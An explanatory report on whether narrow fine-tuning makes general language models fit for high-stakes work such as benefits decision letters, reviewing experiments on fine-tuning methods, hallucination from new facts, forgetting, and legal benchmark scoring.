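# Whether narrow fine-tuning makes general language models fit for high-stakes duties

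## What fine-tuning is and what a high-stakes duty demands

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Offices, courts and law firms fine-tune general models on their own records, hoping to get a specialist model (one adapted to a single field or task) that is more reliable than the general model they started from, called the parent model.

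High-stakes duties are tasks in which an error can deprive someone of money, liberty, health or legal rights. Whether fine-tuning makes a model fit for such a duty involves several questions, because a model can improve at one part of a job while getting worse at another.

### A letter from the benefits office

A realistic hypothetical duty is drafting decision letters for a benefits office that pays a heating allowance to households whose monthly income is below a limit. The office keeps a case file for each claim, with the application form, pay slips and lease, and applies the regulations in force on the day of the claim. The model reads the file and the regulations and drafts the letter, which an officer checks and signs. Suppose the limit was $2,100 until June 30 and is $2,250 from July 1. A claimant who earns $2,180 and applies on July 9 is entitled to the allowance, but a draft that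 applies the June limit would reject her claim, even if it is well written.

Real letters of this kind must include certain information. For Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, eCFR's *§ 431.210 Content of notice* requires the letter to state the action and its effective date, clearly explain the specific reasons for it, and cite the specific regulations that support it. According to Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*, the agency already uses automation to help staff with repetitive tasks such as writing letters, but keeps its AI experiments in controlled environments, cut off from the systems customers use.

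Human offices do not set a high standard of accuracy. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 44% error rate for food stamp denials. It also describes a system that Michigan deployed in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. A fault in a shared system can recur in every case of the same type, whereas a tired officer's mistakes are scattered.

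### How a general model comes about

Pretraining comes first and accounts for most of the training. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the proportions unusually clearly because its makers published the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material on code, mathematics and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little practice in doing what someone asks.

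Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. It is much shorter than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports post-training on 2.1 million worked examples and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. One safety collection supplies 10,957 of the worked examples.

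Most of the model's caution comes from this short stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. That share fell to 3.0% after training on the worked examples, then rose slightly to 3.9% by the end of post-training. An office that fine-tunes the finished model on an archive of benefits letters adds another training stage, which contains no examples of refusing harmful requests.

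### Ways of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest method. The office collects pairs: an input x, here the case file and perhaps the rules, and a target y, the letter that an officer sent. The model assigns a probability to each token of the letter, given the input and the tokens before it, and training moves the weights so as to increase

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over all tokens of all letters. This sum measures resemblance to the archive. An old letter with a wrong income limit earns as much credit as a correct one. If the office leaves the rules out of x, the model can match the letters only by storing the rules in its weights, along with whatever limit applied when the officers wrote them.

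Continued pretraining trains the model on raw text from one field, using the same next-token prediction as pretraining. The benefits office might use its regulations, manuals and published appeal decisions. This could help the model predict the field's vocabulary and typical phrasing, but the text contains no demonstrations of the task, so offices would usually follow continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning.

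Preference training works from comparisons. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then produces new answers and learns from the scores that the second model gives them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. Its data, as *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, are triplets of a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a less preferred answer y⁻. Training makes the following quantity smaller:

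−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺|q)/P₀(y⁺|q) − log P(y⁻|q)/P₀(y⁻|q) ] )

P₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to P₀. The office could pair a letter that gives the reason from the file with one that gives a vague or invented reason.

One earlier case gives some reason to hope that such training makes a model more faithful to its documents. *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers (Türkoğlu, 2026), describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with worked examples and human rankings. When given a text to work from, InstructGPT added information absent from that text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, that training covered many kinds of requests, and the office has only one.

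All these methods can change every weight in the model, which is full fine-tuning. The cheapest common substitute is a LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation), a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it. A model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

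W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number, often 16, and α is a scaling constant. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like its parent model. Training then changes only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, instead of the dk numbers in the full matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216.

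The method is popular because of the savings it brings. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance by training 3.4 to 6.4 million weights, at most 0.41% of each model's weights.

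A small adapter can still have wide effects. W′ multiplies every input that passes through that part of the network, whether it is a benefits file or a request for help with a fraud, and nothing in the equation confines the change to letters. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 78% to 87%. A version of the model trained on the same questions then answered harmful requests largely with single characters, as if they too were multiple-choice questions. The software judging the answers marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. They conclude that researchers should measure task accuracy and safety together.

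Colorado has tried something close to the invented duty. Working with the state's labor department, Magesh and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 46,000 examples. The model drafts the follow-up questions that staff send to people claiming unemployment benefits and to their employers. Claims data could not leave the department's computing environment, so the team needed a model with downloadable weights. Eight staff members then worked on past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, in random order. The tool saved them an average of four seconds a draft, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reviewers who did not know how the drafts were produced showed no clear preference for those written with the tool's help, though all eight staff members called it useful. In a small set of 90 comparisons, reviewers tended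 to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent. The trial did not include the untuned parent model, so the contribution of the fine-tuning itself is unknown.

Fine-tuning through a supplier's website is getting harder. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

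### Two alternatives

Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), keeps the rules outside the model. For each question, a search component fetches the relevant documents, and the model answers from them. In the benefits office, the system would look up the regulation in force on July 9 and give it to the model with the case file. Türkoğlu describes an early test in which a system answered questions about world leaders from an index of Wikipedia. With the 2016 index, it answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the index changed the answers without retraining the part of the system that writes them. Retrieval also adds a new point of failure, because a search that returns last year's regulation gives the model the wrong limit.

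The other alternative is to train a narrow model from scratch, starting from random weights and using only text that suits the duty. Its builders know everything that went into it, but it inherits neither a general command of language nor trained refusals. The obvious difficulty is finding enough text. Colorado's labor and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, according to Magesh and colleagues, while general models learn from trillions. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices, and a narrow model could be far smaller.

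### What fitness for the duty requires

A model that drafts the office's letters has to meet six requirements:

- Its statements are true. The letter gives the income that appears on the pay slips and cites a regulation that exists. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as an invented case or statute, is a hallucination.
- It uses the supplied rules correctly. A letter can quote the $2,250 limit word for word and still compare it with the wrong month's income.
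- Its confidence is honest. If the model marks its readings of leases as 90% certain, about nine in ten of them should prove right. The term for this agreement is calibration.
- It abstains when a document or the necessary knowledge is missing.
- It refuses requests that would cause harm. Researchers often report the opposite, the non-refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse. Many papers call it the "attack success rate".
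- It stays stable when rules change. On July 1 the limit in the letters changes, and the rest of the model's behavior does not.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. Paramkusham found that, after the same kind of adaptation, one small model became less truthful on healthcare and finance while another became slightly more truthful on law and finance, and that changes in refusals followed a different pattern.

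Abstention and refusal need to be distinguished carefully, because a model can express either as "I can't write that letter." Suppose the claimant's June pay slip is missing. The model should abstain by saying that it cannot state her June income and asking for the slip. Once the slip arrives, it should write the letter. Now suppose the file is complete and shows she is entitled, but a manager who wants to save money asks for a letter that turns her down for an invented reason. The model should refuse, and no further document would change that.

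The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls every kind of declining "abstention" and sorts the cases by whether the obstacle lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. The narrower usage limits "abstention" to cases where evidence or knowledge is missing and calls declining because of harm "refusal".

The two behaviors also seem to share internal mechanisms. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests. In each set, one version was unanswerable, for instance because it concerned a person who does not exist, and another was harmful or invasive. They compared how internal activity in six models shifted between ordinary requests and each kind of refusal. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where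 1 means the same direction. A detector trained on safety refusals also identified unanswerable requests with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on unanswerable requests identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance. Training that damages one behavior might therefore damage the other, although similarity inside a model does not prove that it will.

The office's archive is poor training material for either, because it contains only letters that officers sent and leaves out the days when an officer put a file aside to wait for a pay slip. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to abstain.

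### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled training experiments start from one parent model and vary a single thing in the training data, so they can show what causes a change. Before-and-after comparisons give a parent model and its specialist version the same test. They show how much a realistic adaptation changed the model, but seldom which part of the adaptation was responsible. Other tests show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it declines to answer when evidence is missing. Refusal tests show how many harmful requests a tuned model answers that its parent refused. Trials of retrieval grounding and of models trained from scratch show whether an office could get the same benefit without fine-tuning. Records of systems in use show which errors reach real people, but they usually lack a comparison group.

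## Controlled experiments on teaching a model new facts

When an office leaves the regulations out of the training input, the model has to produce the income limit in each letter from its weights. If the parent model already associates the heating allowance with the right limit, the letter gives it practice in recalling that figure. Training still makes the figure more likely when the parent model lacks that association. By 2023 several researchers had therefore conjectured that examples with unfamiliar facts teach the model a general habit of giving an answer of the right form, whether or not anything in its weights supports it.

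Learning new facts may also damage old ones. A model stores all its facts in the same weights, so an adjustment that fixes one answer can make another wrong. A claimant who receives a wrong letter could not tell whether a guessing habit or this damage caused the error, but the remedies differ. A guessing habit calls for different training examples, while damage calls for a way to protect the facts the model already stores.

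Researchers test both ideas with "closed-book" questions, which the model answers without any documents. They first find out which questions the parent model can answer correctly, then fine-tune it on the answers to different mixes of questions it can and can't answer. In most of this work, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the parent model could answer correctly.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

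Most later experiments build on a method from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical one is "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 further answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

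- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer was right all ten times (24% of questions).
- MaybeKnown: it was right some of the time (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was (17%).
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right (36%).

Next they built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the share of Unknown questions ranging from none to all, and fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so nothing the model learned in training could directly supply or contradict a test answer. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was failing on facts it had been able to recall.

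The model learned unknown facts slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were harmless, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The damage came later, as the model learned them. A simple equation fits the results closely (R² = 0.86):

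test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding fraction for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

Training on unknown facts alone did far more harm. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set, though the largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 for the kinds it contained. For example, training on where places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

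Some of the results favor fine-tuning. Training only on MaybeKnown facts worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, and accuracy barely fell over 50 epochs. Training on half-remembered facts seems to help a model recall others like them.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. That suits an office teaching a model a format or tone, but does little for one teaching it new rules, because training stops before the model has learned most of them. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

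### Damage to stored facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as forgetting. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before this training. Accuracy on those facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

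To find the cause, they taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million realistic names reduced its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while learning random labels reduced it by at most 4, however many it learned. Partly scrambled names caused drops between these two, with larger drops for names that the model had represented more like real city names before this training.

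Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. Learning a fact about a new place j changes the score of answer y for an old place h by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The vectors k_j and k_h represent the two places, u_y and u_a stand for answer y and the newly taught answer, and ū is an average over the answers the model currently predicts. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, because the two names have similar representations. Teaching it the same answer for a random label affects Milan less, because the label's representation has little in common with Milan's. Kaplan and colleagues offer this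 as a qualitative account that predicts which facts suffer most but not by how much.

The random labels are evidence against the guessing habit as the main cause of these losses, since both groups of places gave the model equal practice in asserting things it had not known. They do not rule the habit out, because the test questions covered only facts the model had known. Those questions could not show whether it had also begun to guess about things it never knew.

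Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. It has three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher.

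The quantity to minimize in the third step is

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary prediction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The student can still raise the probability of a new answer, but the penalty increases if it disturbs the teacher's ranking of the plausible alternatives. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked equally well, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit.

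The results for the 1.5-billion-weight model were as follows:

| Training method | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | none offered |

A LoRA adapter, the method an office is most likely to use, recovered only about 5 of the lost points. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between words, protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. In the larger models, this worked only when the team trained just one of the several matrices in each attention layer.

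Kaplan and colleagues also trained on ordinary instruction data, using 15,000 examples from the Alpaca collection. Under standard fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% and then fell to just under 80%. With self-distillation, it ended at 85%. The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss from standard fine-tuning was about six questions.

### Which kinds of knowledge suffer

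An office usually adds related facts together, such as a new fee schedule or table of limits, so every fact of one kind is new at once. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that factual hallucinations are worst in this case.

Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then used half of the 2,000 for the known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for the test questions. In each experiment, the fine-tuning data covered known people for three of the four kinds of fact and unknown people for the fourth.

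When the birth years in the training data were unknown to the model, its accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. When the universities were unknown, accuracy on universities fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other kinds of fact fell by about three points at most, probably because the training data still included known examples of them. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell from an already low 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data included no known facts of the same kind. Accuracy fell much more gradually when known facts were mixed in.

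The larger model lost only slightly less accuracy than the smaller one. After one epoch, an 8-billion-parameter model had lost 81% of its accuracy on the affected kind of fact, and a 32-billion-parameter model had lost 74%.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next. As the model learned unknown facts, it gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. A penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady considerably reduced the errors on the affected kind of fact, which suggests that this shift helps cause them. The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, but by only 6.7% on rephrased versions of the same question.

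The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, orders the training data so that the model learns the unknown facts first and finishes on a small batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. The method helped even when the final batch contained no facts of the affected kind. An office would also need to check how many of the new facts the model still recalls after the final batch.

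Continued pretraining did not avoid the problem. With few training steps, accuracy on birth years fell only from 65.5% to 56.0%, but with ten times as much data it fell from 81.7% to 13.0%. The text in this test was questions and answers strung together, so the result may not apply to statutes and manuals.

### Training only on what the parent model knows

Self-distillation and KnownPatch both let the model learn new facts and try to limit the harm. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, instead remove the unknown facts from the training answers, an approach they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. They worked with 3,468 questions and human-written answers from a public collection, and their main parent model was the 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 base model. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

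1. A second language model splits each training answer into single claims and marks those that require factual knowledge. Claims that the question already supplies do not count.
2. It writes five questions about each marked claim, and the parent model answers each question twice.
3. The second model checks whether those answers support or contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions draw a supporting answer and at most two draw a contradicting one.
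4. The second model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it substitutes a statement that there is not enough information to answer.

This removed 20.6% of the claims that needed knowledge and turned 302 answers into abstentions. The whole process cost $44.

The team then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. However, the Recall Rewrite model abstained on 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. A simpler existing method, which deletes claims that the parent model assigns a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with almost no loss of supported claims. This method may be better for an office that needs full letters.

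Becker and colleagues isolated the cause more cleanly by keeping the questions and the 302 abstentions fixed and varying only whether the parent model knew the factual claims in the remaining answers. The fine-tuned model abstained on 214 of the 500 biographies when trained with known claims only, on 13 with an even mix, and on 4 with unknown claims only. Since the number of abstentions in training was the same, the unknown claims seem to have taught the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. This is good evidence for the guessing habit, which Kaplan and colleagues' test could not detect, and both mechanisms are probably at work. The amount of unknown material mattered less than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, since the supported share was 51.8% with known claims only but about 39% in both other cases. The team did not control for answer length, and the answers with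 fewer known claims were somewhat shorter.

Recall Rewrite selects for what the parent model recalls, which is not always true. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The parent model kept answering 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method deleted the correct figure.

### Training in a changed income limit

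Suppose the benefits office fine-tunes its model in July to teach it the new heating allowance limit and 200 other figures that changed at the same time, such as the limits for larger households. Staff write several question-and-answer pairs for each figure. One pair has the question "What is the monthly income limit for the heating allowance?" and the answer "$2,250". The parent model's answer is $2,100.

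In the first few epochs, the model learns to reply with a bare dollar amount. Many of the amounts are still wrong, because it learns the format faster than the figures. If staff stop training at this point, the claimant who earns $2,180 may still get a rejection letter.

If they continue until the model gives all the new figures, it may start getting other answers wrong. The rent allowance limit did not change, but a question about it differs from the heating question by one word. Kaplan and colleagues' results on similar names and Dang and colleagues' results on similar wording both suggest that the rent limit is among the facts the model is most likely to get wrong. A rent letter might then quote $2,250. A test that covered only the new figures would miss this error.

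The model may also still give the old limit after training. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned a changed fact through a LoRA adapter still gave the outdated answer to between 3.6% and 9.8% of reworded questions, depending on the test set. In this office the old limit is sometimes correct, since an appeal about a June claim still uses the $2,100 limit. The training pairs would therefore have to include dates, and the model would have to learn both limits.

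A changed rule may be harder to teach than a new one. Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts about real subjects, because these could contradict something the model already knew and so test a different process. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports an experiment with such contradictions. Models learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, then 1,000 statements that contradicted the second group. Learning these statements badly damaged recall of the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to them.

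These remedies only partly suit this case. Ending the training with unchanged limits, as in KnownPatch, is easy and probably worthwhile. Self-distillation might work against the update, because a teacher copied from the parent model still tends to answer $2,100. Kaplan and colleagues also tested it on facts the model did not know, rather than on facts that had changed. Recall Rewrite would delete $2,250 from the training answers because it contradicts the parent model's answer.

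If staff put the regulation into each training input, however, the model can read the limit there, and Recall Rewrite would leave it in. The training pairs would then give the model practice in using a supplied rule. Retrieval grounding likewise supplies the rule in the input when the system is in use. In *KARLA* (2026), replacing an external store of facts updated a model's answers immediately, with 96.1% accuracy, while models trained with LoRA needed hundreds of training steps to learn the revisions.

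### How far the experiments reach

Three of the four main experiments scored mostly short answers to factual questions. Becker and colleagues scored longer texts, but each described a single person or thing, and a language model checked them. None of these tests required the model to combine several facts from a file with a rule and draw a conclusion, as writing a benefits letter does. Legal questions are closer to that work, but the evidence on them comes from before-and-after comparisons.

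Most of the models had between 1 and 8 billion weights. The largest whose size is public, Dang and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model, is small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026. Most of the experiments also started from base models, whereas an office would usually fine-tune a finished assistant that has already had some training in when to abstain.

Researchers can be certain that a model did not already know invented facts, but these facts are less realistic. An invented person with four attributes has no connections to anything else, while a real income limit appears in regulations, forms and appeal decisions. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with real Wikidata facts and found the same pattern, but with a smaller loss. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell by 37% of its original value, compared with more than half in the main experiment.

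## Before-and-after comparisons on legal and expert tasks

Most before-and-after comparisons on legal tasks report gains from fine-tuning, some of them large. But a higher score can mean that the model handles the law better or that it has learned to write answers in the form that scores well, and some studies distinguish these explanations much better than others.

### Gains from training on legal questions

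In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop inventing statutes. They first built a test, LegalHalBench, from 1,988 questions on Chinese law involving more than 800 legal provisions. The civil questions came from people who had contacted a law firm by phone or online, and the criminal ones came from court judgments. An answer can misname a law, misnumber a provision, invent a provision, cite a real but irrelevant one, or recommend something the law forbids. The main measure is the percentage of statutes quoted in a model's answers for which the name, number and text are all correct.

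The training had two stages. For the supervised stage, the team had GPT-4-turbo answer 12,149 questions from a public collection. They looked up each statute it cited in a database of real statutes, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answer to fit the closest match. For another 3,883 examples, GPT-4-turbo wrote a question and an answer about a given provision. The second stage was three rounds of a form of DPO, with the corrected answer preferred over the model's own. Before each round, the team dropped the questions that the model now answered well without inventing a statute, so the later rounds concentrated on the hard ones.

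GLM4, a Chinese chat model with 9 billion weights, quoted 6.5% of statutes correctly at first, 26.9% after the supervised stage and 38.4% after the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16.0%. Even the best model got more than 60% of its quoted statutes wrong in some respect. A model gets no credit for citing the right provision if it paraphrases the text, so part of the gain probably comes from practice in reciting statutes word for word. On a separate ten-point scale for how truthful the advice was, GLM4 rose only from 8.5 to 9.1, below GPT-4o's 9.3.

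These gains are compatible with the controlled experiments in which learning new facts damaged old ones, because those experiments tested facts outside the training set, while LegalHalBench tests the skill that the training targeted. Hu, Gan and colleagues also gave untuned models three retrieved statutes with each question, but this brought GLM4's answers little closer to the reference answers. They did not report the rate of invented statutes for that test, so the comparison does not show which approach is more accurate.

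Whether fine-tuning helps can depend on the training examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions and answers from the text of German statutes, then fine-tuned two models on them with rank-16 LoRA adapters. They generated one training set with a single simple prompt. For the second, they asked for questions at four levels of difficulty and had a reviewing model discard unsupported or repetitive pairs, which left 23,905 of 31,777. Under section 857 of the civil code, for example, possession passes to the heir. The simple prompt produced a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. A harder question from the second set was whether a sole heir already possesses a dead tenant's valuables when an acquaintance removes them before the heir can reach the apartment.

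Training on the graded set raised the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3's score from 36.8% to 76.4% on open questions about the civil code. The test questions came from sections the training examples did not cover. The simple set raised Gemma's score only to 46.6%, and it made the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 worse. On open questions about legal documents from the web, Llama's score fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than 3 points in every case.

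Gemma's jump from 36.8% to 76.4% on the open questions probably overstates what it learned about the civil code, because its score on multiple-choice questions about the same code rose only from 67.0% to 75.1%. GPT-4.1 graded the open answers, and Gemma may have learned to write the kind of answer GPT-4.1 accepts from thousands of short training answers that name the law and section. GPT-5, with no legal fine-tuning and at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 74.7% on the open questions and 78.8% on the multiple-choice ones.

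A Korean project shows a similar gap between wording and quality. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 legal AI services, including Harvey, to choose their tasks. These were summaries, complaints, petitions, multiple-choice questions, and questions with and without a source document. People with legal training helped prepare the examples. The team then trained an 11.5-billion-parameter Korean model with continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They mixed general text into both stages because this gave better results on the legal tasks than legal text alone.

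The main comparison is with larger general models, but a smaller experiment compares the fine-tuned model with its parent, the same model before fine-tuning. Overlap with the wording of the reference texts, measured by ROUGE-L on a 100-point scale, rose by 60%, from 23.4 to 37.3. The average grade from GPT-4o rose by only 9%, from 6.99 to 7.65. Each task had just 100 test items.

Jang and colleagues also compared three ways of using statutes in the training examples, which is relevant to whether an office should include its regulations in the training input. Multiple-choice accuracy was 65% when the question included the statute, 64% when they left the statute out, and 56% when the model had to produce the statute along with its answer.

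### How scoring can create a gain

In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent gain came from the answer format. They fine-tuned six small models, the largest with about 5 billion weights, on questions about Bangladeshi law. They trained three LoRA adapters for each model, changing only the random seed, to see how much the results varied by chance. The training split had 1,728 examples in Bangla and English, each with the section of law needed to answer it. Of these, 541 were multiple-choice questions whose target was a single line with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and a letter.

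The test was the 2022 and 2023 Bangladesh Bar Council examinations, with 199 usable questions in each of the two languages. A search component supplied five sections of law with each question. The team scored the same 398 items in three ways:

- Exact line: the answer counts only if the model writes the required line and nothing else.
- Lenient: a program looks for an answer letter anywhere in the text.
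- Direct: the researchers write the start of the answer line themselves and take whichever of the four letters the model considers most probable as the next token.

Before fine-tuning, the 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model scored 4.0% by the exact-line method, 33.2% by the lenient one and 51.0% by the direct one. Afterward it scored 54.0% by all three, so the gain ranged from 3 to 50 points depending on the scoring method. The original model often ranked the right letter first but wrote it in the required format only 5.8% of the time. The other two training runs gave similar results, with exact-line gains of 50.8 and 52.8 points and direct gains of 3.8 and 5.5.

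The gains for one training run of each model, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Direct gain | Lenient gain | Exact-line gain | Parent's answers in required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +3.0 | +20.9 | +50.0 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.8 | +10.3 | +39.7 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +3.5 | +6.5 | +9.8 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −2.5 | +10.1 | +10.1 | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.8 | +0.8 | +9.3 | 81.7% |
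| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 98.7% |

Whether the parent Gemma model or its fine-tuned version looks better depends on the scoring method. The apparent gains from fine-tuning were largest for the two parent models that had seldom followed the format.

A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its software checks drafts by looking for a line that reads "Decision: approved" or "Decision: denied". A parent model that writes "We are pleased to approve your claim" fails every time, while a fine-tuned model that has learned to include the line passes whenever its decision is correct. The office would see a large improvement even if the decisions were the same. Following a format is somewhat useful, especially if other software reads the letters, but Mahadi and colleagues did not test whether the parent model might do so after being shown one finished letter in its instructions.

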